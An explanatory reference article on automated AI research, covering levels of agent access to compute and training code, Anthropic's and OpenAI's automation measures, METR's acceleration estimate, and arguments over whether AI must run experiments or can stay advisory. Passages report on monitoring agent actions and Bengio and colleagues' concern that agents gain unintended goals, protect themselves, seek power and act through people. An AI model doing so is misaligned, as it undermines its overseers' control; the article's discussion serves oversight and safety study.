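# Automated AI research and the access it needs to compute and training code

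## What automated AI research is and what access it uses

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI models. The work includes both science and engineering: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training and testing models, and analysing the results. Programmers have always used software to build software, but language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, have more recently become good enough to work as research agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a research task in several steps. A research agent can not only explain an error message, as a chat assistant can, but also open the files, write a program, run it, fix errors and run it again.

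Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use their own models to help develop the next ones. They hope this will speed up their AI progress, and the speed-up could compound, since a better model does more of the research and the next one arrives sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors in a repeating cycle. Neither company claims to have reached that point, and OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

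A system that just answers questions needs only the question, but a research agent may need the company's code, its past results, permission to run programs, and time on the computing cluster (the thousands of linked chips on which the company trains its models). People disagree about how much of this access the benefits of automated research depend on.

### How a company develops a leading model

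A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. The expensive part is the main training run, a long job on a large share of the company's chips that produces its next leading model. Engineers usually split training into pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and post-training, in which further practice and feedback teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers first test their ideas in many smaller runs. The computing power for these runs is called experiment compute, and it comes from the same limited supply of chips as the main training run and the service the company sells to users.

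OpenAI describes its research as a labour-intensive process for getting each new improvement into one of its core models. Someone has to think of the improvement, write tests of the model's performance, build software to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add successful improvements to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the others.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, breaks the process down in more detail in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. O\*NET is a database that divides about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its tasks for computer scientists, such as "analyze problems to develop solutions", are too broad to show which parts of an AI researcher's job have been automated. Epoch's replacement has over sixty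 tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The three researchers considered sorting the tasks by pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model), but decided against it because a task such as writing experiment code would appear under every stage.

An example shows how the phases connect. Suppose a team suspects that its company's next model would be better at mathematics if worked solutions made up more of the training data. Someone first has to *decide* whether the idea deserves people and chips. This takes research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Epoch's example of a task that needs it is choosing whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. The team then *designs* an experiment by choosing which sizes of small model to train, which mixtures of data to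 compare, and how large a gain would count as a success. To *build* it, they put together a set of test problems and write the code that generates and filters the solutions.

Epoch divides the *run* phase into watching runs in progress, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. In the made-up case, the team launches a dozen small training runs, one crashes overnight when a chip fails, and somebody has to notice and restore it. When the runs finish, the team has to *analyse* them. The hard part is finding out whether the model really improved at mathematics or whether some of the test problems had leaked into its training data. Finally, they *communicate* the result, perhaps in a memo to the people who choose what goes into the main training run. Those people are then back in the decide phase, this time deciding how to use far more compute.

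Epoch's researchers call the list a first attempt and have asked for corrections. They also note that it describes how people do AI research today, while AI systems might one day make progress in entirely different ways. Corrections may not fix this weakness. Even the memo might become unnecessary if agents have other ways to pass on what they found.

### Five levels of access

This reference defines five levels of access for AI systems, which are not an industry standard. An adviser sees only what a person shows it. A reader can open code and results itself but cannot change them. An experimenter can run experiments within a compute budget. A contributor can change the shared training code that everyone's runs depend on. An operator can start, alter and stop main training runs and allocate compute. Each level includes the powers of those before it. The adviser and reader levels together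 make up the advisory role, in which a person carries out every action.

| Phase | Adviser | Reader | Experimenter | Contributor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Comments on options that a person describes | Searches past results for neglected options and ranks them | Picks its own next experiment within the budget | Picks which improvements to put into the shared code | Divides compute among projects; ends or extends a main run |
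| Design | Suggests an experiment from a summary | Writes a plan that fits the existing code | Revises the plan after each trial | Plans changes to the shared training system and makes them | Sets the configuration of a main run |
| Build | Writes code that a person copies in | Writes a change to code it has opened; a person applies it | Writes and executes experiment code in a separate workspace | Changes the shared training code itself | Changes the code of a main run in progress |
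| Run | Explains an error message that a person pastes in | Watches the logs and alerts a person | Starts, stops and restarts its own experiments | Runs experiments on shared code that it has changed | Starts, restores, alters or stops a main run |
| Analyse | Interprets figures that a person supplies | Opens the raw results and looks for errors | Runs follow-up tests of its explanation | Adds a new test to the shared training code | Acts on its diagnosis of a main run |
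| Communicate | Drafts a memo from a person's notes | Drafts a memo from results it has found | Reports on its own experiments | Documents its changes for other users of the code | Reports the state of a main run and its own decisions about it |

An agent's level depends on who carries out the action, whether or not a person must approve it first. An agent that may change the shared training code only after a person approves the change is still a contributor, working with a handoff, which is a point where the work waits for a person to read, approve or carry out something. If the agent hands over the finished change and a person adds it to the shared code, the agent is a reader. The code could be identical in both cases, so a company could move an agent from one level to the other without any change in the agent's ability.

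Access would also be divided less neatly in practice than in the columns. The levels describe the permissions of a particular agent on a particular job rather than ranking models. A company might let one agent run experiments for a small team and limit another, built on the same model, to reading logs.

### Automation levels measure something else

Alongside its list of tasks, Epoch published a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of a task AI does. Anthropic has since adopted it with the labels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table uses Epoch's names and definitions, slightly shortened, and adds an illustrative example in the last column.

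| Level | Epoch's name | What the AI does | Finding out why an experiment failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | A researcher reads the logs alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polish; the way of working stays the same | The researcher asks what an error code means |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The AI summarises the logs; the researcher works out the cause |
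| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The AI checks each explanation that the researcher proposes |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The AI finds the fault and writes a repair, which the researcher approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | The AI notices the failure, repairs the fault and repeats the experiment |

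This scale measures how much of a task the AI does, not how much access it has. Suppose the team with the worked solutions has a reader-level agent. A researcher describes the idea in one sentence. The agent reads the company's code, designs the comparison, writes the program and prepares the launch command, which the researcher reviews and runs. The next morning, the agent opens the results and writes the analysis. Although a person started every run, the agent meets Epoch's definition of AL4 because it did most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising and approving.

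Conversely, a company might give a fairly simple AI system the power to restart a main training run whenever a chip fails, while engineers do all the harder work of judging whether the run is healthy. The system's automation level for looking after runs would be low, but it would have an operator's access.

The scales constrain each other only near the top. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, as Anthropic uses the term, an AL5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. An adviser cannot do this for any task, because it depends on a person to show it things. Only an operator could do it for the task of starting a main training run.

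Epoch also rated its own tasks, based on how people at leading companies typically work, not on the most that AI could do. Globaia, a site that charts data on AI, has gone through all 62 tasks. Writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code are all rated as led by AI. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating compute are rated at level 1, and no task reaches level 5. The ratings are the best guesses of three outside researchers, who call them quite subjective. But if they are even roughly right about launching runs, the purely advisory arrangement in the example above is no longer usual at leading companies.

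### How much of the work AI does now

Outsiders can test some of the relevant skills. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether it can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later. But reproducing a finished paper falls far short of speeding up a company's work, and Anthropic says that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show AI's effect on AI development. Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the public record as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

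Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright presented Anthropic's R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026 in a company post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude "leads" (AL4) 26% of Anthropic's AI research as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Globaia gives the share for the months between as 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June and 22% in July. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. A year earlier, most of it was at the level where AI only assists.

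How far to trust the index depends partly on how Anthropic built it. The company started with its own records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, it sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from these records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

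One of Anthropic's models graded the work of Anthropic's models. The company acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of a standard method across the industry, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Globaia reports that the model's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time, whereas two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The model did fairly well as a judge, but the low agreement among staff suggests that the scale's levels are not sharply defined. This matters because the 26% depends entirely on where the line falls between AL3 and AL4, and roughly two-thirds of the work sits at AL3. A slightly more generous judge could raise the figure a good deal, and a stricter one could lower it. The steep rise since February is better evidence than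 the 26% itself, because a constant bias in the judge would not by itself produce such a rise.

The word "drives" in the title of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is stronger than the index supports, because at AL4 a person still supervises the work and approves the output.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The count leaves out other platforms and doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that every action these agents take goes through an automated monitor before it executes. Since the monitor checks the agents' own actions, people are not carrying out every step for them.

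OpenAI used different measures in its post of 6 September. It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim rests on OpenAI's own definition and measurements. People stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and they still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

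By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. OpenAI counted agent workdays by adding up the running time of its agents, including subagents started by other agents, and dividing the total by eight hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the ratio amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, but many agents run at the same time, so no single AI is doing three days of research in one. An hour of agent running time also has no fixed equivalent in hours of human work.

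The other figure is for inference, here meaning the computing an agent uses when it runs. In mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI priced this at the rates it charges outside customers, so the sums describe the volume of use and not what the company pays. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the data cover most agent use but not all of it. Use at the 90th percentile is more than ten times the median, which suggests that a minority of very heavy users accounts for much of the 3.1.

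OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch's phases and found growth in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, but technical help and run monitoring have grown notably since. An agent that monitors runs needs at least read access to the logs as they come in.

The closest available measurement of how much automated AI research speeds up a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training and compute data, results from unreleased models, and staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main estimate, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the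 rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Globaia, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate from these numbers that AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

METR gave very little weight to its most dramatic numbers, which came from informal Slack polls. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. They answered quickly, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. The benchmark evidence is stronger, but it depends on which models are included. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,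 and the ratio drops to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. According to METR, the lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, but too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to those tests.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a company analysis within weeks. METR's judgement is independent but covers only one company.

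METR also found that the acceleration comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. Fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, though METR saw "some signs" that they will play "a larger role soon", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. "Assistance" here describes how much of the work is automated, not what the AI can access. An assistant in METR's sense may well run experiments all day under a researcher's direction, which puts it at the experimenter level or above, so the doubled pace doesn't show that an advisory role is enough. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's workdays distinguish an agent that can only read a log from one that can restart the run.

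A company would lose some of its speed-up each time it moved its agents one column to the left in the table of access levels, such as from contributor to experimenter or from experimenter to reader. The dispute is over how large each loss would be.

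## The case that the payoff depends on access

People who expect automated AI research to lose much of its payoff without access to compute and training code argue that AI research proceeds mainly by trial. Researchers change something about a model or its training, run the changed version, and keep the change if the results improve.

1. AI progress comes mostly from many small trials.
2. A trial teaches something only when somebody runs it.
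3. Whoever runs trials faster and in greater number learns faster.
4. People cannot run trials at the speed, or in the number, that AI allows.
5. Therefore an AI system that cannot act loses most of its value for AI research.

All four premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. They don't support the word "most" in the conclusion. Even if every premise is true, a company could keep nearly all of the payoff with its agents in an advisory role if people slow the trials down only a little. Premises 1 to 3 would also hold in a laboratory that used no AI. They are reasons to run many trials, and only premise 4 is a reason for the AI to run them.

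Supporters consider automated AI research the most strategically valuable use of AI, because the gains compound from one model to the next and because a rival that gives its agents more access may pull ahead. CSET expects competition to make companies automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences.

### Who says that AI research needs access

Some of the plainest statements that automated AI research depends on access come from people who worry about that access. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write that models meant to automate AI research "will need extensive access" to the company's codebases, training infrastructure and compute, and that this access increases the damage a misbehaving model could do. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe internal systems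 that can read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, and they count deep integration and extensive permissions among "the very features that generate value".

These writers have no obvious motive to exaggerate the need for access, so their agreement is some evidence for it. But they write about oversight, and they assume the need without measuring how much value would remain if a company withheld access.

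Anthropic argued in June 2026 that large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon the results come back. It was answering the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice matters most. Anthropic replied that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic has direct experience of this work, but it also sells the agents that would do it.

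### Branwen's argument against AI that only advises

The general form of the argument predates research agents. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. He thought almost any software could work this way, so a very capable AI could remain a "tool", much safer than an agent and still extremely useful.

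Branwen thinks that tools lose to agents in two ways, one of which is economic. As the rest of a process speeds up, its slowest step takes a growing share of the total time (Amdahl's law). If a person causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, improving the trading program can never make the firm more than twice as fast. Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the person mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

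Branwen's other argument is that agents learn better, because they can choose which examples to train on, what new data to ask for, how long to compute, which settings to try next, and which experiment to run. Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that every number below an unknown cut-off belongs to one class and every number above it to another, and a learner has to locate the cut-off to within 1% of the range. It needs on the order of a hundred examples if they are picked at random, but only about seven if it can repeatedly ask about the midpoint and discard half the range. Branwen cites the general result that, for an allowed error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

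There is also a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, provided the agent has enough experience to learn when to hold back. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. The proof is correct, but the agent could still be no better than the tool, and the proof covers only performance, not the harm from actions that go wrong. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

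Much of Branwen's list also falls outside what a company means by access. When a model chooses how long to compute or which parts of a question to concentrate on, the choice happens inside the model, so a model that only gives advice can make it too. In the cut-off example, the whole saving comes from choosing the question. If a person looked up each answer, the learner would still need only seven answers and would lose only a little time on each round. His example of AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, is different. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself in far too many games for a person to have moved the stones. Branwen's case against a person in the loop is therefore strongest where there are a great many short rounds, and AI research does not always work that way.

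### Small trials and large ideas

Premise 1 would fail if a few large ideas had produced most of the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to showing this for the years 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 over that period. The researchers reversed individual improvements in a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements had saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together less than a factor of ten.

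The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. This is roughly the product of 352 for the switch to Transformers, 3.7 for a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data (known as Chinchilla scaling), and 2.6 for all the smaller improvements combined. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and on that scale the two largest supply 88% of the gain.

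The study extrapolates a long way from its experiments, in which the largest model had about 29 million weights, and the result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's performance improves with size. The study includes no experiments on training data and stops at 2023, so it leaves out the later gains from reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. It also measures only computation saved, while some small changes matter because they keep training stable. Large ideas need trials too. Researchers arrived at the Chinchilla rule by training models of many sizes and comparing them. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that progress comes from small changes than against the claim that it requires trials.

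Anthropic's account could still be right despite Gundlach and colleagues' result, because a company trying to improve its next model cannot wait years for another idea as large as the Transformer. But if small changes to algorithms gave only a 2.6-fold improvement in eleven years, the steady progress between large ideas must come mostly from scale, data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

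A second difficulty is that small experiments can miss the benefits of some new methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that these benefits appear mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method could even do worse in small tests and still do better in large ones. If the most informative trials are large and few, a person could start each one without adding much delay. Someone who favours access could conclude instead that agents need bigger budgets.

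Agents' own research can be just as lopsided. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that redesigned an image classifier and raised its accuracy by about 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Roughly four-fifths of the gain came from the first idea the agent accepted, which was to add a feedforward sublayer. This is a stock component of Transformers, and an adviser could presumably have suggested it from general knowledge. The agent later made many attempts at adjusting settings with almost no gain, and it progressed again only after it received tools for searching the research literature. This is a single project on a small problem, and it started from a weak design with an obvious improvement available. Leading companies have long since made the obvious improvements, so they probably spend more of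 their time on small gains.

### Predicting a trial instead of running it

The better an AI system can predict how a trial will turn out, the weaker premise 2 is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well five recent models can do this. They ran 288 ideas that AI models had proposed for eight past data-science competitions. Each of the five models received the existing code and its score, the idea and the change to the code, and had to predict the new score.

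The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of change for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variance in the outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea available, compared with 36% for the weakest AI model. Accuracy varied a lot by task, and every model underestimated large changes, which is a problem because researchers most want to find large improvements. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which ideas to run but cannot yet replace running them.

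Language models are better at predicting which research changes will work when they can read records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups, which had used more than 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They measured how well a model could rank untried changes from best to worst, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could read past results from the same set-up. On one set-up they compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with the records beat the strongest without them.

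An agent at the reader level could have all of this by reading the company's past results and ranking the untried ideas, without running anything, so a good archive makes the advisory role more valuable. But somebody had to spend the 171,000 hours to create the archive, and it loses value as the research moves on. Records from other set-ups helped less, raising the score from 0.63 to 0.73.

Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, and can do so with less computing time. The model in *MLE-World* (2026), trained specifically to forecast the results of machine-learning programs, needs less than a tenth of the computing time of large general models, so it can screen many candidates before anyone runs them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, tested how well models of different ages predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models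 have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and the best accuracy that random variation in training allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030. Until then, researchers will still have to run most experiments that could change their minds.

### More trials or better ones

In the main results of TasteVal, choosing trials well made a far bigger difference than a modest increase in their number could have made. Each participant, human or AI, ran experiments one at a time on a single H100 chip, with a budget of 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, although the 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The expert could match the final score of an older model, o1, with about 7% of o1's computing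 budget.

In another comparison, a single agent and a pair of agents that divided the work had the same computing budget. The single agent carried out roughly three times as many training runs but did no better.

The case for access is stronger for running experiments faster than for running more of them. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only gives more experiments per round. Twenty experiments run in sequence can each build on the one before, which is impossible if all twenty run at once. CSET describes the same need in other sciences, where even top experts cannot find an answer by reasoning alone and have to let one result shape the next test. If a person must start each experiment, every round includes a wait, and more chips cannot make up for the lost rounds.

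The best example of agents learning quickly by trial is an Anthropic project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Agents working in parallel proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the agents had far more working hours than the two researchers, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Most importantly, Anthropic did not report a comparison with agents whose experiments people ran for them. The project is good evidence that agents with access can learn quickly, but it does not show how much of the improvement they would have lost without that access.

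### People as the slow step

The argument therefore rests mostly on premise 4, which would be false if trials were already waiting for something other than people, such as chips. Wang and colleagues start from this situation, in which agents can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them, because a plausible change is easy to think of but takes a lot of computing to test. If a training run takes all night, the minute a person spends launching it hardly matters, but if it takes two minutes, the person may be the largest source of delay. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the mix of short and long trials and on how much spare computing a company has.

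The number of agents seems to give the case more support. With about 30,000 agents at work at once on a single Anthropic platform, people could not carry out every action for them. But an agent can prepare a hundred experiments for a person to launch with one command. The person must then either read a hundred plans or approve them unread, and approving them unread would leave the agent's role advisory in name only. Anthropic already has a version of this problem, since code review has become a bottleneck as its staff and agents produce more code. Understanding the work takes longer than launching it, so a company that wanted people to understand every trial would lose that time whatever level of access its agents had.

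Jaffe and Sherburn also come close to testing whether an AI system has to run experiments itself to be useful. The model under test in TasteVal could not run any experiment code. It described each experiment in words, and a separate AI coder wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 times the expert's level with the separate coder and 0.80 times when it did both jobs itself, a difference well within the noise. So the model that chooses the experiments apparently loses little when another system runs them. But that other system was also an AI, which worked at machine speed without rest, and a company that copied the arrangement would still have an AI system at the experimenter level. A better test would put human engineers in the coder's place and count the hours, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not do.

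Even if that comparison showed that people are very slow, the argument would support giving agents access only up to the experimenter level. A company rarely starts a main training run, so the delay a person adds there is small compared with the length of the run, and the four premises don't require an agent to control it.

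## The case that AI can remain an adviser

People who would keep AI in an advisory role can agree that AI research requires running trials, but they deny that the AI has to run them. They can argue that a company would keep most of the speed it gains from AI even if people carried out every action, which measurements could settle. Or they can argue that the company would lose much of that speed but should accept the loss, because the speed is not worth the danger. Neither argument depends on the other. An engineer who sees no great danger could still find advice sufficient, and somebody who expects an advice-only rule to slow AI research a lot could favour it for that reason.

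### Little is lost

Nearly everything an AI system contributes to research by thinking can reach a person as text. An idea for an experiment fits in a paragraph, and its design fits in a page. Programs, diagnoses of failed runs and the commands that start new runs are also text. The company's researchers have permission to act on all of this, and they already act on written proposals from one another. On this view, giving an agent more access saves the researchers copying and waiting but doesn't improve its ideas. That fits the TasteVal result, in which a model chose experiments about as well when a separate AI coder ran them.

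The case is weakest for coding. An agent at the reader level cannot run programs, even for a ten-second check on invented data, so it hands over untested code. Programmers find many of their mistakes by running their code, and a researcher who has to pass each error message back to the agent will soon tire of it. A sensible defender would let the agent test its code in a sealed workspace with no access to the cluster. By the definitions used here, that agent is an experimenter with a tiny compute budget. The claim that little is lost by keeping AI as an adviser is much more plausible with this exception.

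A second argument concerns what would speed up AI research. Forecasters often measure how long a task an AI system can complete alone, as METR does with its "time horizon", and expect AI research to speed up as that length grows. Daniel Paleka rejects this inference in a forum post, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He thinks whole research projects are hard to automate because they depend on taste and other intangibles that nobody knows how to train. A company could try rewarding a model for complete projects, from idea to result, but each result would come long after the idea, and there would be few results to train on.

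Researchers also spend much of their time on smaller tasks, and companies can train models for those directly. Paleka's list includes turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, checking code for bugs, spotting anomalies in data, and monitoring experiments and flagging problems. A company can produce many examples of each task with clear right answers, or record what its own researchers type and train a model to imitate them. Neither method requires a new discovery in machine learning. AI could therefore make researchers much faster, by shortening the time between an idea and its result, even if it is poor at doing research on its own.

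How much a company gains this way depends on whether it is short of compute, engineering time, or good judgement about messy results. A company that has more promising ideas than its staff have time to implement, and doesn't want to hire, is short of engineering time. Even a model with no judgement about results would be valuable there, because the staff supply the judgement. This weakness would start to matter once coding no longer slowed the research.

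Paleka's view is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's acceleration comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. But he is arguing about which skills are worth training, and he doesn't discuss access. An AI adviser could do every job on his list except running experiments and fixing minor faults along the way. He doesn't estimate how much of the gain comes from that job, and it could be a large part.

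### A training run whose loss spikes

A made-up case shows what an agent could find out at each level of access. During training, engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. It should fall quickly at first and then slowly. Forty days into a main training run, the loss jumps by a third within a few steps and stays high. The engineers know of four likely causes, which are a bad batch of data, weight updates that are too large, a faulty chip that returns wrong numbers, and a mistake in recently changed code. Until someone finds the cause, thousands of chips keep training a damaged model.

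An adviser learns of the jump in the loss only when the engineer on duty wakes up and pastes in the loss curve. From the curve it can list the four possible causes and the checks that would distinguish them. It asks for the size of the adjustments just before the jump, the code changes since the last restart, and the readings from each machine, which the engineer fetches one at a time. The adviser may well find the cause this way, but it can ask only for records it has reason to expect, so it will never come across an odd detail by accident. If the engineer glances at the readings and reports that they look normal, the adviser has to rely on her judgment.

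A *reader* notices the jump within minutes and wakes the engineer. It checks the readings from every machine and finds that the trouble began on one of them, two steps before it reached the rest. That machine had just received a file that repeats the same few characters for pages. The reader can rule out two of the four causes, because nobody has changed the code for three weeks and the adjustments were normal in size until the jump. It can't tell whether the file or the chip was responsible, because either would have left the same traces. More reading won't help, since the logs contain no case of that file on another chip.

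The next step is to load a saved copy of the model from just before the jump and feed it the same file on a different machine. If the loss jumps again, the file caused it, and if it doesn't, the chip is the likely cause. A reader writes this test and the engineer starts it. An *experimenter* can start the test without the engineer, see the result, and go straight on to a second test that depends on the first, such as whether smaller adjustments would let the run survive files like this. None of the three can repair the main run, so a person has to restore the saved copy and restart it.

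In this case, an AI that can run experiments learns nothing that an AI with read access could not learn by asking an engineer to run the tests. Running the tests itself saves time, and it saves more when the fault requires more tests. An AI that only gives advice in a chat window also misses evidence that nobody thought to show it. If this case is typical, a company that lets its agents read everything but not run experiments gives up much less than one that keeps them in a chat window.

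The experimenter's advantage might also disappear at full scale. A model this large may not fit on the few machines in an experiment budget, and a smaller model might train on the same file without trouble. The experimenter would then have to ask a person for part of the main cluster to run the decisive test, just as the reader does.

### Something is lost, and should be

The fullest proposal for an AI that advises without acting is the "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world but have no goals in it. A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They worry that companies train agents in ways that can instil goals nobody intended, and that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself and gain power. In their account, agency comes in degrees and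 depends on intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system.

An advisory role limits what an AI system can do but doesn't change any goals it has. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system without goals. A company could do either without the other. Bengio and his colleagues want to remove the goals because a system that only answers questions still influences the people who act on its answers, and it could pursue any goals it had through them.

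The design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. The system treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and separately estimates whether the claim is true. If a memo reported that a new data mixture had improved a model's mathematics, the system would take as fact only that a researcher wrote this, and would then estimate how likely the improvement is to be real, given that test problems sometimes leak into training data.

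Bengio and colleagues expect this system to "dramatically accelerate" science, and they describe a research cycle in which it never has to act. It holds several competing theories, each with a probability, and proposes experiments that would best tell them apart. People carry out the experiments, or simulate them, and add the results to the data. The measure of a good experiment is its expected information gain, which is the average, over the possible theories and outcomes, of

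log₂ [ P(outcome, if this theory is true) / P(outcome, averaged over all theories) ].

The loss spike is a small example. Suppose the file and the chip are equally likely to be the cause. If the file is the cause, running it on a different machine will certainly produce another jump, while the probability of a jump averaged over both theories is one half. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the gain is one bit, which is enough to identify the cause. Running the file again on the *same* machine would produce a jump under either theory (assuming any chip fault persists), so the ratio is 1 and the gain is zero.

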